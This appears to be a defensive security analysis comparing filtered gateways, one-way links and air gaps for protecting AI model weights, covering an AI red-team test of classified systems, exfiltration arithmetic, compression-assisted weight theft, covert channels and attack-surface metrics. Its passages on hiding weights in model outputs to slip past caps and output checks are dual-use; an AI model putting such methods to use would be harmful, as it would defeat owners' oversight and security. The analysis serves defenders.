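US senator Mark Warner described a far more dramatic test at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned in passing that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA). The Banking Committee's own account, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), leads with the danger of advanced AI chips reaching China.

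If that were literally true, it would be very important evidence, because governments keep many classified networks separate from the internet. But later accounts were much more modest. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours during tests with US intelligence agencies. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

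The Economist had quoted Warner's words, which spread widely online. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the publication's defence editor later wrote that a US official had said Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official described the work as a red-team exercise on internal networks. The editor admitted that quoting Warner without caveats had been a mistake, and thought the testers had surely used Mythos "alongside other tools under very particular conditions". *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (Wright, 2026) cites federal officials who told the New York Times that Mythos found vulnerabilities but did not exploit them, and that outside hackers or a foreign intelligence agency would be very unlikely to be able to reproduce the tightly controlled setting.

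These corrections are also weakly supported. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that the Associated Press account rests on a single unnamed official, and officials have a reason to play down weaknesses in classified systems. Still, three news organisations obtained broadly similar accounts from officials, and the only source for a break-in is Warner's second-hand remark. Mythos therefore probably found flaws quickly from a position that the agencies had given it.

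The testers' starting position matters more than their speed. Officials have not said publicly where the testers started, what separated the networks, how many systems they tried, or how long the same testers would have needed without Mythos. The phrase "internal networks" suggests that they worked from inside. If so, they didn't have to cross the outer boundary, and the reported "hours" don't measure how long it takes to break in from outside or to exfiltrate data. An analyst can't use the figure to estimate C, P or A, the attacker's chances of success against the connected, partially isolated and air-gapped systems.

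The episode bears indirectly on the choice between those systems. If AI models can quickly find flaws in software that outsiders have never been able to probe, owners can rely less on the defences behind the boundary and must rely more on the boundary itself. An attacker also has to connect the AI model to the target. A model in a distant data centre could use a two-way gateway to try something, read the reply and try again thousands of times a day. It couldn't do this across a full air gap or a one-way link, although an attacker might smuggle in a smaller model that works alone. AI could therefore raise P much more than A, which would lower retained protection. No published test has established how large this effect is.

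### When the testers fail

Red teams often run out of time, and leaving out their unfinished tests underestimates how long a breach takes. Suppose five teams each have 30 days. Three break in, on days 6, 11 and 19, and two are still outside at the end. The successful teams took 12 days on average, but that leaves out the 60 days the other two teams spent trying. If the chance of a breach is the same every day, a better estimate is the total time divided by the number of breaches, which is 96 days divided by 3, or 32 days, almost three times the first figure.

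Now suppose none of the five teams breaks in. The owner has 150 days of testing without a breach and may be tempted to call the network secure. Under the same assumption, the probability of 150 clean days is e^(−150λ), where λ is the breach rate per day. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence:

λ = 3.0 / 150 = 0.02 breaches per day

At that rate, the probability of at least one breach in a year is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 365), or more than 99.9%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but five clean tests can't rule out the higher rate.

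More testing helps very slowly.

| One-year breach probability to rule out | Clean days needed | Clean 30-day tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | About 1,580 | 53 |
| Above 10% | About 10,400 | 346 |
| Above 5% | About 21,300 | 711 |

The last row amounts to 58 years of testing. Several teams could work at the same time, and AI agents could attack hundreds of copies of a network in parallel. But those runs wouldn't be independent, because agents running on the same model tend to miss the same things. A copied network also has no suppliers and no employees who bring in USB drives.

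A handful of tests is also too few to compare two networks. If five teams fail against the partially isolated network and five fail against the air-gapped one, both P and A could still be anywhere from zero to almost 100% over a year, so retained protection could take almost any value. Breaches of both networks would give more information, but five of each are still too few. If the isolated network took twice as long to breach on average, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 0.5 to 7.4, so isolation might have made the attack faster. This again assumes a constant rate. Breach times may vary less when skilled teams repeat a well-planned attack, and fewer tests would then be enough.

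A constant rate is often unrealistic for isolated systems. An attack that depends on infecting a supplier might need 40 days of preparation before it has any chance of working. Five 30-day tests would all miss it, however weak the defence, but one 150-day test might find it. By contrast, a competent team will find easy routes in the first week or not at all, so later days without a breach add little evidence about them. A few long tests therefore suit an owner worried about patient attackers better than many short ones.

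These limits also apply only to attackers like the testers. A state with a zero-day for the gateway might get through on the first day, even if a team without one would fail for all 58 years. Testers can't fully imitate such a state, so more clean days from the same team don't reduce this uncertainty.

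## How fast can data leave through a restricted connection?

A red team can't show how long a patient state would need to break in. Once an attacker is inside, though, simple arithmetic gives the shortest time in which a large file could leave. That makes data transfer the most calculable part of the comparison between partial isolation and a full air gap. The formula is

minimum transfer time = size of the data / usable outgoing rate

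The usable rate is the part of the connection's outgoing capacity that the attacker can fill with stolen data. If legitimate traffic uses half of a capped line, the theft takes at least twice as long, but a cautious analyst assumes the attacker can use the whole line. The estimated time excludes the time needed to break in.

An ordinary connection that carries 1 gigabit per second could send 1 terabyte (TB), a plausible size for a frontier model's weights, in about 2.2 hours. A cap on outgoing data lengthens this time and limits the total loss. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB.

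### RAND's limits

RAND's 2024 report gives example limits for three of its security levels. At SL3, staff may run their own code on the weights if the server limits its total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. SL3 also permits other ways of working that have no such limit. The SL4 limit is about 5% a year across all connections, though RAND says more research is needed to set this figure accurately. The SL5 limit is 50 GB a month by all routes.

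A thief may not need the whole file, because a less precise copy or only part of the model might still be useful. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that a thief could use a copy a tenth of the model's actual size or smaller. The table applies the limits to a 1 TB model.

| Example limit | Output allowed per year | Time for the full 1 TB | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
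| SL3: one server at 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND's SL3 examples are inconsistent. In one, a server sending 400 KB an hour stays well under the 1% limit. RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, so RAND probably wrote "bits" for "bytes". RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher using the full quota would take out 1.2% of a 1 TB model in a year, which is over the limit, and all 50 together could take out 60%.

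The SL5 limit also looks odd, since it allows 12 times as much output from a 1 TB model as the SL4 limit. One reason is that RAND set it in gigabytes rather than as a share of the weights, so the two limits are equal for a 12 TB model and the SL5 limit is stricter for larger ones. SL5 also includes every SL4 control, so any network connection would still have to stay within the 5% limit, and staff would have to carry the rest of the 50 GB out by hand. SL5's extra protection against bulk theft therefore comes mainly from requiring several people to approve each transfer rather than from a slower rate.

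Extra copies of the weights can also make theft faster. RAND allows an organisation to keep the weights in several protected systems, and its SL4 limit applies to each system's connections. An intruder who controlled ten such systems could take a different tenth of the file from each, which would cut the time for the full 1 TB from 20 years to two.

Two years is long enough if defenders stop the transfer or the model loses its value in that time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three speeds of theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A fast theft, such as 10,000 servers each leaking a ten-thousandth of the weights, is over before anyone can respond. One that takes days or weeks gives defenders a chance to find and stop it. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that has lost its value. A leading model would still be useful to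 the thief after a two-month transfer, but almost certainly useless after 20 years.

### Can a service work under such a cap?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether caps work and how burdensome they are. The burden depends on what the system is for. The SL4 limit for a 1 TB model is about 137 megabytes (MB) a day. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB, that is enough for roughly 4,600 users, which might suit a research team. At the same rate, a public service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 TB a day and need about 22,000 separately capped copies of the model. An intruder who controlled all the copies could then take the full 1 TB in eight hours without any copy exceeding its cap.

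Compressing the legitimate text would let an owner set a lower cap or serve more people under the same one. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed chatbot conversations to about an eighth of the size that the common gzip format achieved. They also tested a more extreme design, in which the protected model only answers ten yes-or-no questions and a weaker model outside writes the reply. On problems that the protected model could solve and the weaker one could not, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the weaker model's answers, depending on the test. But on most of the tests, the weaker model did about as well when it answered its own ten questions, so the ten bits from the protected model added little on those tests.

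In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues leave owners to choose a cap that makes theft of the weights infeasible within an acceptable period, given the model's size and the expected attacker. To keep legitimate output small, they suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the protected enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks, which they acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

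### From transfer time to the chance of escape

A long transfer also gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put this into a simple model. They assume that the attacker already controls a server that answers customers, and can send data out only by hiding it in answers to accounts that the attacker also controls. The theft then takes T days:

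T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker uses, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defenders have the same chance, p, of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it finishes unnoticed is

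(1 − p)^T

If stealing the full-size weights would take 200 days (an invented figure), a thief who could shrink them 16-fold would need 12.5 days.

| Daily chance of detection | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 200 days | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 12.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 13% | 88% |
| 5% | Less than 0.01% | 53% |

At 1% a day, the smaller file would probably escape, while the full-size file probably would not. Halving the cap on the outgoing rate would double the transfer time and square the chance of escape, lowering it from 13% to about 2% for the full-size file.

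The daily chance of detection matters at least as much as the size of the file, but nobody has measured it. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1% and call the value highly situational. They use the same value however fast the attacker sends data, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Sending 16 times as much data per day would probably be easier to detect, so a real attacker might have to choose between speed and stealth. Brown and colleagues also treat any detection before the transfer finishes as a complete failure for the attacker, although defenders may need days to respond and part of a model may have some value.

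Brown and colleagues' own example is a model of 3.6 TB with 100 million daily users, 200,000 of whose accounts belong to the attacker. They assume that a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. Putting their figures into the formula gives these times:

| What the average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Weights shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
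| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, with 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Adding one image per user per day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than shrinking the weights 32-fold does. An owner can therefore slow theft considerably by limiting what a protected system may send out. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished images and sound to users, so that only text has to leave the protected machines.

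Brown and colleagues report that attackers could shrink a model's weights 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs". Their tests support the lower end of this range better than the upper end. The main tests used two small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured how much ability the models kept after compression using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

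| Model | Reduction in size (from 16 bits per weight) | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost little at 14-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. The larger one lost 22 points at only 11-fold, but they spent much less effort on restoring it afterwards, so the comparison isn't a fair test of how size affects the loss. The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more comes mostly from Llama-3-70B, for which they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full tests of what the model could still do. They did not test a frontier model.

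But an owner who relies on a cap can't dismiss the upper end. If a frontier model were still useful after a 16-fold reduction, extracting it under RAND's SL4 limit would take 15 months instead of 20 years. After a 100-fold reduction, it would take 10 weeks under the SL4 limit and only six days under the SL5 limit. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

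Checking the model's outputs can slow a theft further. In tests, checks by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues cut the rate at which data could be hidden in outputs by a factor of at least 200. But Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that such checks can limit this kind of theft but can't stop it entirely.

### The older theory of hidden channels

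In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a program that handles secrets could leak them through a covert channel, a route that relies on effects nobody designed for communication. For example, a program might answer some requests quickly and others slowly, and an accomplice who timed the answers could read a message in the delays.

The capacity of a covert channel is the highest average rate at which it can carry data reliably. Suppose each answer takes either 1 or 2 milliseconds and the accomplice can always tell which. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that fit into t milliseconds. The last answer in a message took either 1 millisecond or 2, so

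N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This number grows by a factor of about 1.618 every millisecond. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, 0.69 bits per millisecond, or about 690 bits per second. Random delays reduce the capacity by making the two kinds of answer harder to tell apart, but they also slow down honest users.

The US Department of Defense turned this theory into official guidance in its 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The department classed a covert channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and it wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit every ten seconds.

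RAND's SL4 limit for a 1 TB model is about 12,700 bits per second, or 127 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. The two figures are compatible because they are meant to protect data of very different sizes. At 100 bits per second, 1 TB would take about 2,500 years to leave, but a page of text would take only four minutes. Even at 1 bit per second, which the Orange Book called acceptable, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

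The US Naval Research Laboratory applied the theory to a one-way connection. When a less secret network sends files to a more secret one, the sender normally needs an acknowledgement that each file arrived. Those acknowledgements are a return path, and malware on the more secret network could send data out by varying their timing. A data diode blocks them completely, but then the sender can't tell whether a file was lost or the receiver is overloaded.

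The laboratory's "pump", which Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz described in 1993, sits between the two networks, stores each incoming message and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows the receiver's recent speed, so the sender slows down when the receiver falls behind. The random variation hides most of the exact timing that malware would need for signalling, but a little information still gets through because the receiver can influence the average. The pump retains most of a diode's protection against leaks while making transfers more reliable, and designers can calculate an upper limit on what leaks.

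In 1994 Moskowitz and Kang warned against relying on capacity alone. Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel with zero capacity can still pass a short message, for instance if each bit takes longer to send than the one before. An owner protecting a short secret should therefore also estimate how long the first few hundred bits would take to send.

### Rates from connected, isolated and air-gapped systems

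Klein (2021), in *Subverting Stateful Firewalls with Protocol States (Extended Version)*, measured covert channels out of partially isolated networks where machines can't contact the internet directly but can reach a firewall or a neighbouring network. Data left at about 41 to 7,200 bits per hour, depending mainly on the operating system.

For full air gaps, the best-known measurements come from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University. AirHopper (2014) sent data by radio from a computer's display equipment to a mobile phone up to 7 metres away. BitWhisper (2015) used heat to signal between computers up to 40 centimetres apart, and LED-it-GO (2017) used the flashing light on a hard drive.

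| Situation | Rate in bits per second | Time for 1 TB | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected service that sends 1,000 GB a day, all usable | 93 million | 1 day | Almost none |
| RAND's SL4 cap for a 1 TB model | 12,700 | 20 years | 0.02 seconds |
| Isolated network behind a firewall (Klein) | 0.01 to 2 | 127,000 to 22 million years | 2 minutes to 6 hours |
| Air gap, drive light (LED-it-GO) | Up to 4,000 | At least 63 years | 0.06 seconds |
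| Air gap, radio (AirHopper) | 104 to 480 | 530 to 2,400 years | 0.5 to 2.5 seconds |
| Air gap, heat (BitWhisper) | 0.0003 to 0.002 | More than 100 million years | 1 to 11 days |

The first row is an example from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. They write the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but their result of about one day for a 1 TB model is correct only if the traffic is in gigabytes. Confusing bits with bytes changes the answer by a factor of eight, as it does in RAND's SL3 example.

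Two of the air-gap channels are faster than anything Klein measured, but this doesn't make an air gap leakier than a firewall. The Ben-Gurion experiments need a receiver within a few metres or in sight of the light, whereas Klein's receiver could be anywhere on the internet. Both kinds of attack also require malware already running inside the isolated system. ESET found no confirmed real attack that used physical emissions. Owners can also weaken the air-gap channels, for example with the shielded rooms and equipment racks that Thiergart and colleagues require.

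RAND's cap, in the second row, is a maximum that hardware enforces, so an attacker can't exceed it on that connection by any method. The laboratory rates in the rows below are the best that particular researchers achieved, and others might do better. The difference hardly matters for the theft of a 1 TB file, because even a channel 100 times as fast as the fastest in Klein's tests would need more than 1,000 years to send it.

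### What a cap can't stop

Against a remote thief who wants the whole model, a strict cap on outbound data can retain nearly all of an air gap's protection on the network route. This requires the transfer to take longer than the weights stay valuable, or long enough that the defenders are very likely to notice.

The same cap gives almost no protection to a small secret. A page of text is about 3,000 bytes and would take two seconds to send under the SL4 cap, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. To keep the key from leaving within a year, an owner would have to limit the connection to less than one bit a day, and no useful connection is that slow. Output checks have the same weakness. Some of the hidden traffic that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word). They conclude that such rates might make stealing the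 weights slow enough, but would not keep small secrets from being stolen.

Passwords and keys therefore need other defences. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips that run the model to store their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read, so an intruder on that computer has no key to send. Research ideas are harder to isolate because people have to use them, and RAND notes in its 2026 report that they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

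A cap on the connection also doesn't limit data carried out on a disk. An insider who carries a 1 TB drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 13 gigabits per second, about a million times the SL4 cap. Like infected USB drives, this route raises both P and A, but it can matter more under partial isolation if a strict cap forces staff to use disks for large transfers. Encryption protects those disks only while the thief lacks the key, and the key is small enough to leave through the capped connection.

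## What can be learned from counting attack surface and defensive layers?

A transfer-time calculation assumes that the attacker is already inside. To compare how hard systems are to enter, analysts often count the openings an attacker could use, the unknown flaws an attack would need, or the layers of defence. Counting takes little effort, and two analysts who follow the same rules should get the same total, but it is much less clear how that total relates to the chance of a successful attack.

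### Counting the openings in a program

The idea of measuring attack surface developed at Microsoft. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003), Howard advised installing only the features a user needs, so that less code is open to attack. Howard also devised the relative attack surface quotient, a score for Windows machines that adds up features attackers tend to use. The score originally covered 17 kinds of feature, and Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*.

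Each feature adds a weight to the score. A socket, where a program listens for network traffic, adds 1.0. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it has an administrator's powers, so a service with both adds 2.1. Following Microsoft's security checklists lowered the score from 598.3 to 395.4 for Windows NT 4.0 with its optional web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000.

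Machines set up this way escaped the Code Red worm, which spread through the web server. Many owners of infected Windows 2000 machines, including one of the paper's authors, hadn't known they were running a web server. Counting attack surface is a good way to find needless openings like this.

But a score that falls by a third doesn't mean the risk falls by a third. Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total, since it adds together unlike things. A system with many open sockets and no weak accounts could get the same score as one with no open sockets and many weak accounts. They recommend comparing one kind of feature at a time, and only between versions of the same system.

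The score is also poorly suited to measuring isolation. Unplugging a machine's network cable would leave its score almost unchanged, because its services would still be listening. Howard and colleagues suggest using separate scores for local and remote attacks instead.

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the list of Windows features with a method that works for other software. They count three kinds of opening: functions that pass data in or out of the program, channels such as network connections, and stored files that an attacker might also read or write. Each opening contributes its damage potential, d, divided by the effort, e, that an attacker needs to gain access to it:

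attack surface = (Σ d/e for functions, Σ d/e for channels, Σ d/e for files)

For example, a function that runs with full control of the machine has a d of 5. If anyone can reach it without logging in, e is 1 and the function adds 5 to the total. If the attacker has to log in first, e is 3 and the function adds only 1.67.

The team compared two programs that serve files over the internet:

| Program | Functions | Channels | Files |
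|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | 322 | 1 | 18.9 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392 | 1 | 17.6 |

ProFTPD looks safer when judged by its functions and slightly less safe when judged by its files, so the choice depends on which kind of attack the owner fears more. The paper prints 312.99 for ProFTPD's functions, but its own counts and weights give 322.

The ranking can also depend on the choice of weights. Manadhata and colleagues tried raising the weight for full control from 5 to 37, keeping the weight for an ordinary user's rights at 3, and widening the scale for effort. ProFTPD then scored 1,785 for its functions and Wu-FTPD 1,672, which reversed their ranking.

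The evidence that the method works is modest. Fourteen of 20 experienced system administrators agreed that damage divided by effort indicates how likely attackers are to use an opening. Microsoft's severity ratings for 202 cases were also higher when the flawed code had more privileges and lower when an attacker needed more access. Manadhata and colleagues did not test whether the totals predict real attacks, and they left side-channel attacks out of the metric.

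The total also leaves out what lies behind each opening. *Beyond the Attack Surface* proposes simulating an attacker's path through a program's functions instead, on the grounds that software is much more complicated than its surface. The same problem arises in a network, where an attacker may have to get through several machines to reach the one that matters.

### Counting unknown flaws across a network

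An attack graph maps the routes an attacker could take into a network. For each step, it records what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a connection to the next machine, and what the attacker gains. Analysts usually build these graphs from known flaws, so a fully patched network appears to have no routes in.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed counting unknown flaws as well, and developed the idea further in *k-Zero Day Safety* (2014). They assume that any service an attacker can reach over the network might contain a zero-day, and ask how many different zero-days the attacker would need:

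k = the smallest number of different zero-days in any route to the asset

Their introductory example has two machines behind a firewall. The first runs a website and SSH, a program for logging in remotely. The second runs only SSH, and the firewall stops outsiders from connecting to it. An attacker with one SSH zero-day can use it to take over the first machine and then the second, so k is 1. If the first machine accepts SSH connections only from approved addresses, the attacker needs a second flaw, for instance in the website, and k rises to 2. A scan for known flaws would show no difference in security between the two settings.

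The count can also reveal mistakes that are hard to spot by eye. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, k is 2 before the owner adds a backup server. Depending on where the backup goes, k stays at 2, rises to 3 because the attacker has to compromise both copies, or falls to 1 because the backup gives the attacker a new route to the original.

Finding k can be impractical for a large network. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out that computing k exactly is intractable and that the method assumes a complete attack graph. Checking whether k reaches a small target such as 3 is much faster, and a small isolated network is easier to map.

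### The count at four kinds of boundary

In an invented network, an office computer is exposed to the internet and a protected server holds the model weights. The only possible link to the server is from the office computer. Both machines are fully patched and run different software. The table extends k to cover getting data out of a machine as well as taking control of it.

| Link between the two machines | Zero-days to sabotage the server from outside | Zero-days to steal the weights from outside | Zero-days to get the weights out if malware is already on the server |
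|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered gateway, both directions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One-way link, inward only | 2 | No network route | No network route |
| One-way link, outward only | No network route | No network route | 1 |
| No link | No network route | No network route | No network route |

With the gateway, the attacker needs one flaw to take over the office computer and another in the server software that handles the permitted traffic. Stolen data can then leave by the same route. Each one-way link blocks the routes that need traffic in the other direction. With the outward link, malware already on the server can send the weights to the office computer, where the attacker needs one flaw to collect them. If the two machines ran the same flawed software, the number of flaws needed with the gateway would fall from 2 to 1.

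"No network route" corresponds to an infinite k. Wang and colleagues note that an owner can always achieve this by isolating every asset, but say the result has little practical value. An infinite k doesn't mean that A, the attacker's chance of success against a full air gap, is zero. If an employee brings in an infected USB drive, the attacker may not need any zero-days, whichever link the owner chose. One assumption about staff therefore lowers k from infinity to zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if an analyst assumes there might be an insider on every machine, no network is safe and the metric can't rank networks.

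Even a finite k is hard to convert into a probability. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of holding each zero-day that a route requires, independently of the others. A route that needs two works 9% of the time, and one that needs three works 2.7% of the time. For an attacker with a 95% chance of holding each one, the figures are 90% and 86%. Stuxnet used four zero-days, so needing three instead of two might not have stopped its makers. Requiring an extra flaw also raises the attacker's costs, but k doesn't measure by how much.

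The number of routes also matters, but k depends only on the shortest one. If the first attacker had ten separate routes that each needed two different zero-days, the chance that at least one worked would be 61% instead of 9%, though k would still be 2.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

Most of the ways into a building don't appear on a network map. RAND drew up a broader list of 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal model weights, in nine categories:

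| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking someone into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting a model to run code through a prompt |
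| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising equipment the organisation buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The physical, supply-chain and human-intelligence categories contain 15 vectors, and cutting a network cable doesn't by itself remove any of them. The number that remain is probably higher than 15, because RAND's list also includes digital access to air-gapped networks and side-channel attacks, which pick up unintended signals from equipment.

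An air gap leaves 15 of the 38 vectors open, but that doesn't mean it leaves 39% of the risk. RAND chose the vectors to cover different kinds of attack, not to represent equal shares of risk. It included most of them because it found evidence of real use or because experts thought them likely, which doesn't establish how often attackers use them. An armed break-in and a bribe each count as one vector, although RAND's experts scored how feasible each vector was for different attackers. RAND could also have split bribery into cash, favours and job offers, which would have raised the percentage without changing the risk.

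Attackers can also switch methods. Suppose an attacker always uses the most promising one, and the best network attack has a 60% chance of success. For the same list of vectors, cutting the cable removes only a sixth of the risk if the best remaining method has a 50% chance, but more than nine-tenths if it has a 5% chance.

Some attacks need several vectors. A bribed employee might install malware that sends the weights out over the network, and an air gap would stop this attack even though it began with a bribe. Counting bribery among the vectors that an air gap leaves open would therefore overstate the remaining risk.

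The 15 vectors affect retained protection less than one might expect. Let s be the chance that an attacker succeeds through people, suppliers or physical access, and assume that it is the same for all three designs. Let c be the chance of success over the network against the connected system, and p the chance over the network under partial isolation. If the two kinds of attack are independent and the air gap stops every network attack, then

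C = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)

P = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)

A = s

retained protection = (C − P) / (C − A) = (c − p) / c

The s cancels out. In the base case, C is 0.80, P is 0.35 and A is 0.20, so s is 0.20, c is 0.75 and p is about 0.19. Partial isolation then retains 75% of the protection. If s rises to 0.50 because the guards are careless, C rises to 0.88, P to 0.59 and A to 0.50, but retained protection is still 75%. The relative risk, P / A, falls from 1.75 to 1.19. With careless guards, the owner gains less from either form of isolation and has less reason to pay for the stricter one.

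This result fails if the choice of isolation changes s, for instance by replacing USB drives with a one-way link. An analyst can look for such cases by marking which of the 38 vectors in RAND's list have a different chance of success under the two designs. The list is more useful for this than for calculating percentages.

### Counting layers of defence

RAND also counts layers in its security levels, calling for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. This defence in depth means that other controls still protect the weights when one fails. At SL3, RAND wants owners to assume that attackers have unexpected access, perhaps because they are insiders or have studied the system for longer than its developers. It justifies the four layers at SL4 by citing attackers who have many zero-days and whose abilities may be years ahead of public knowledge.

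If each layer fails with probability f and the failures are independent, all n layers fail with probability fⁿ. With an f of 0.3, four layers all fail 0.8% of the time. But one cause may defeat every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator account that controls them all. If the probability of such a shared cause is b, the chance that all the layers fail is

b + (1 − b)fⁿ

| Level | Layers | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, 5% chance of a shared cause |
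|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

Going from four layers to eight makes failure more than 100 times less likely if there is no shared cause, but lowers the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0% if there is one. The owner would do much better to keep four layers and reduce the chance of a shared cause to 1%, which would lower the risk to 1.8%. That might mean using separate administrators or different suppliers for each layer.

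The shared cause also affects the comparison between partial isolation and an air gap. Suppose the boundary is one of four layers, and that a filtered gateway fails with probability 0.3 and an air gap with probability 0.1. If all the layers fail independently, the system with the gateway has three times the risk of the one with the air gap. With a 5% chance of a shared cause that defeats either design, the gateway system has only 1.1 times the risk. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore exaggerate the relative advantage of the air gap, unless the air gap blocks the shared cause. An air gap would block a remote login to the administrator account, for example, but not a bribed administrator.

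These figures also depend on the attacker. Someone who can defeat each layer 90% of the time would get through four independent layers 66% of the time and eight 43% of the time. The number of layers also depends partly on how the owner defines them, since two rules on the same firewall can be described as two layers. The k-zero-day count is stricter because it counts a flaw once even if two machines share it, though it would still miss the bribed administrator.

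### If one opening is enough

The usual objection to counting openings, as to counting known flaws, is that an attacker needs only one that works. How serious this objection is depends on the attacker's skill. The table shows the chance that at least one opening works, assuming the openings are independent and equally easy to exploit.

| Openings | Attacker who can exploit 1% of openings | Attacker who can exploit 20% of openings |
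|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% |

Removing 90 openings is a large improvement against the weaker attacker, but removing openings makes little difference against the stronger one until almost none are left. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a particular bug is a detail.

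Dowd's remark also supports removing openings. At SL4, RAND wants owners to reduce the attack surface until they can thoroughly check and monitor everything security-critical that remains, often by hand. A team might manage that for one simple gateway, but no team can do it for a hundred complicated services. Removing openings therefore helps both by leaving fewer to attack and by making it feasible to check the rest thoroughly.

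Closing an opening has sometimes been enough to stop an attack. The Sasser worm spread through an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. According to Manadhata and colleagues, Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 while reducing its attack surface, and the worm did not affect that version. This protection did not require Microsoft to know about the flaw. But Sasser could attack in only one way, and a determined state would have looked for another.

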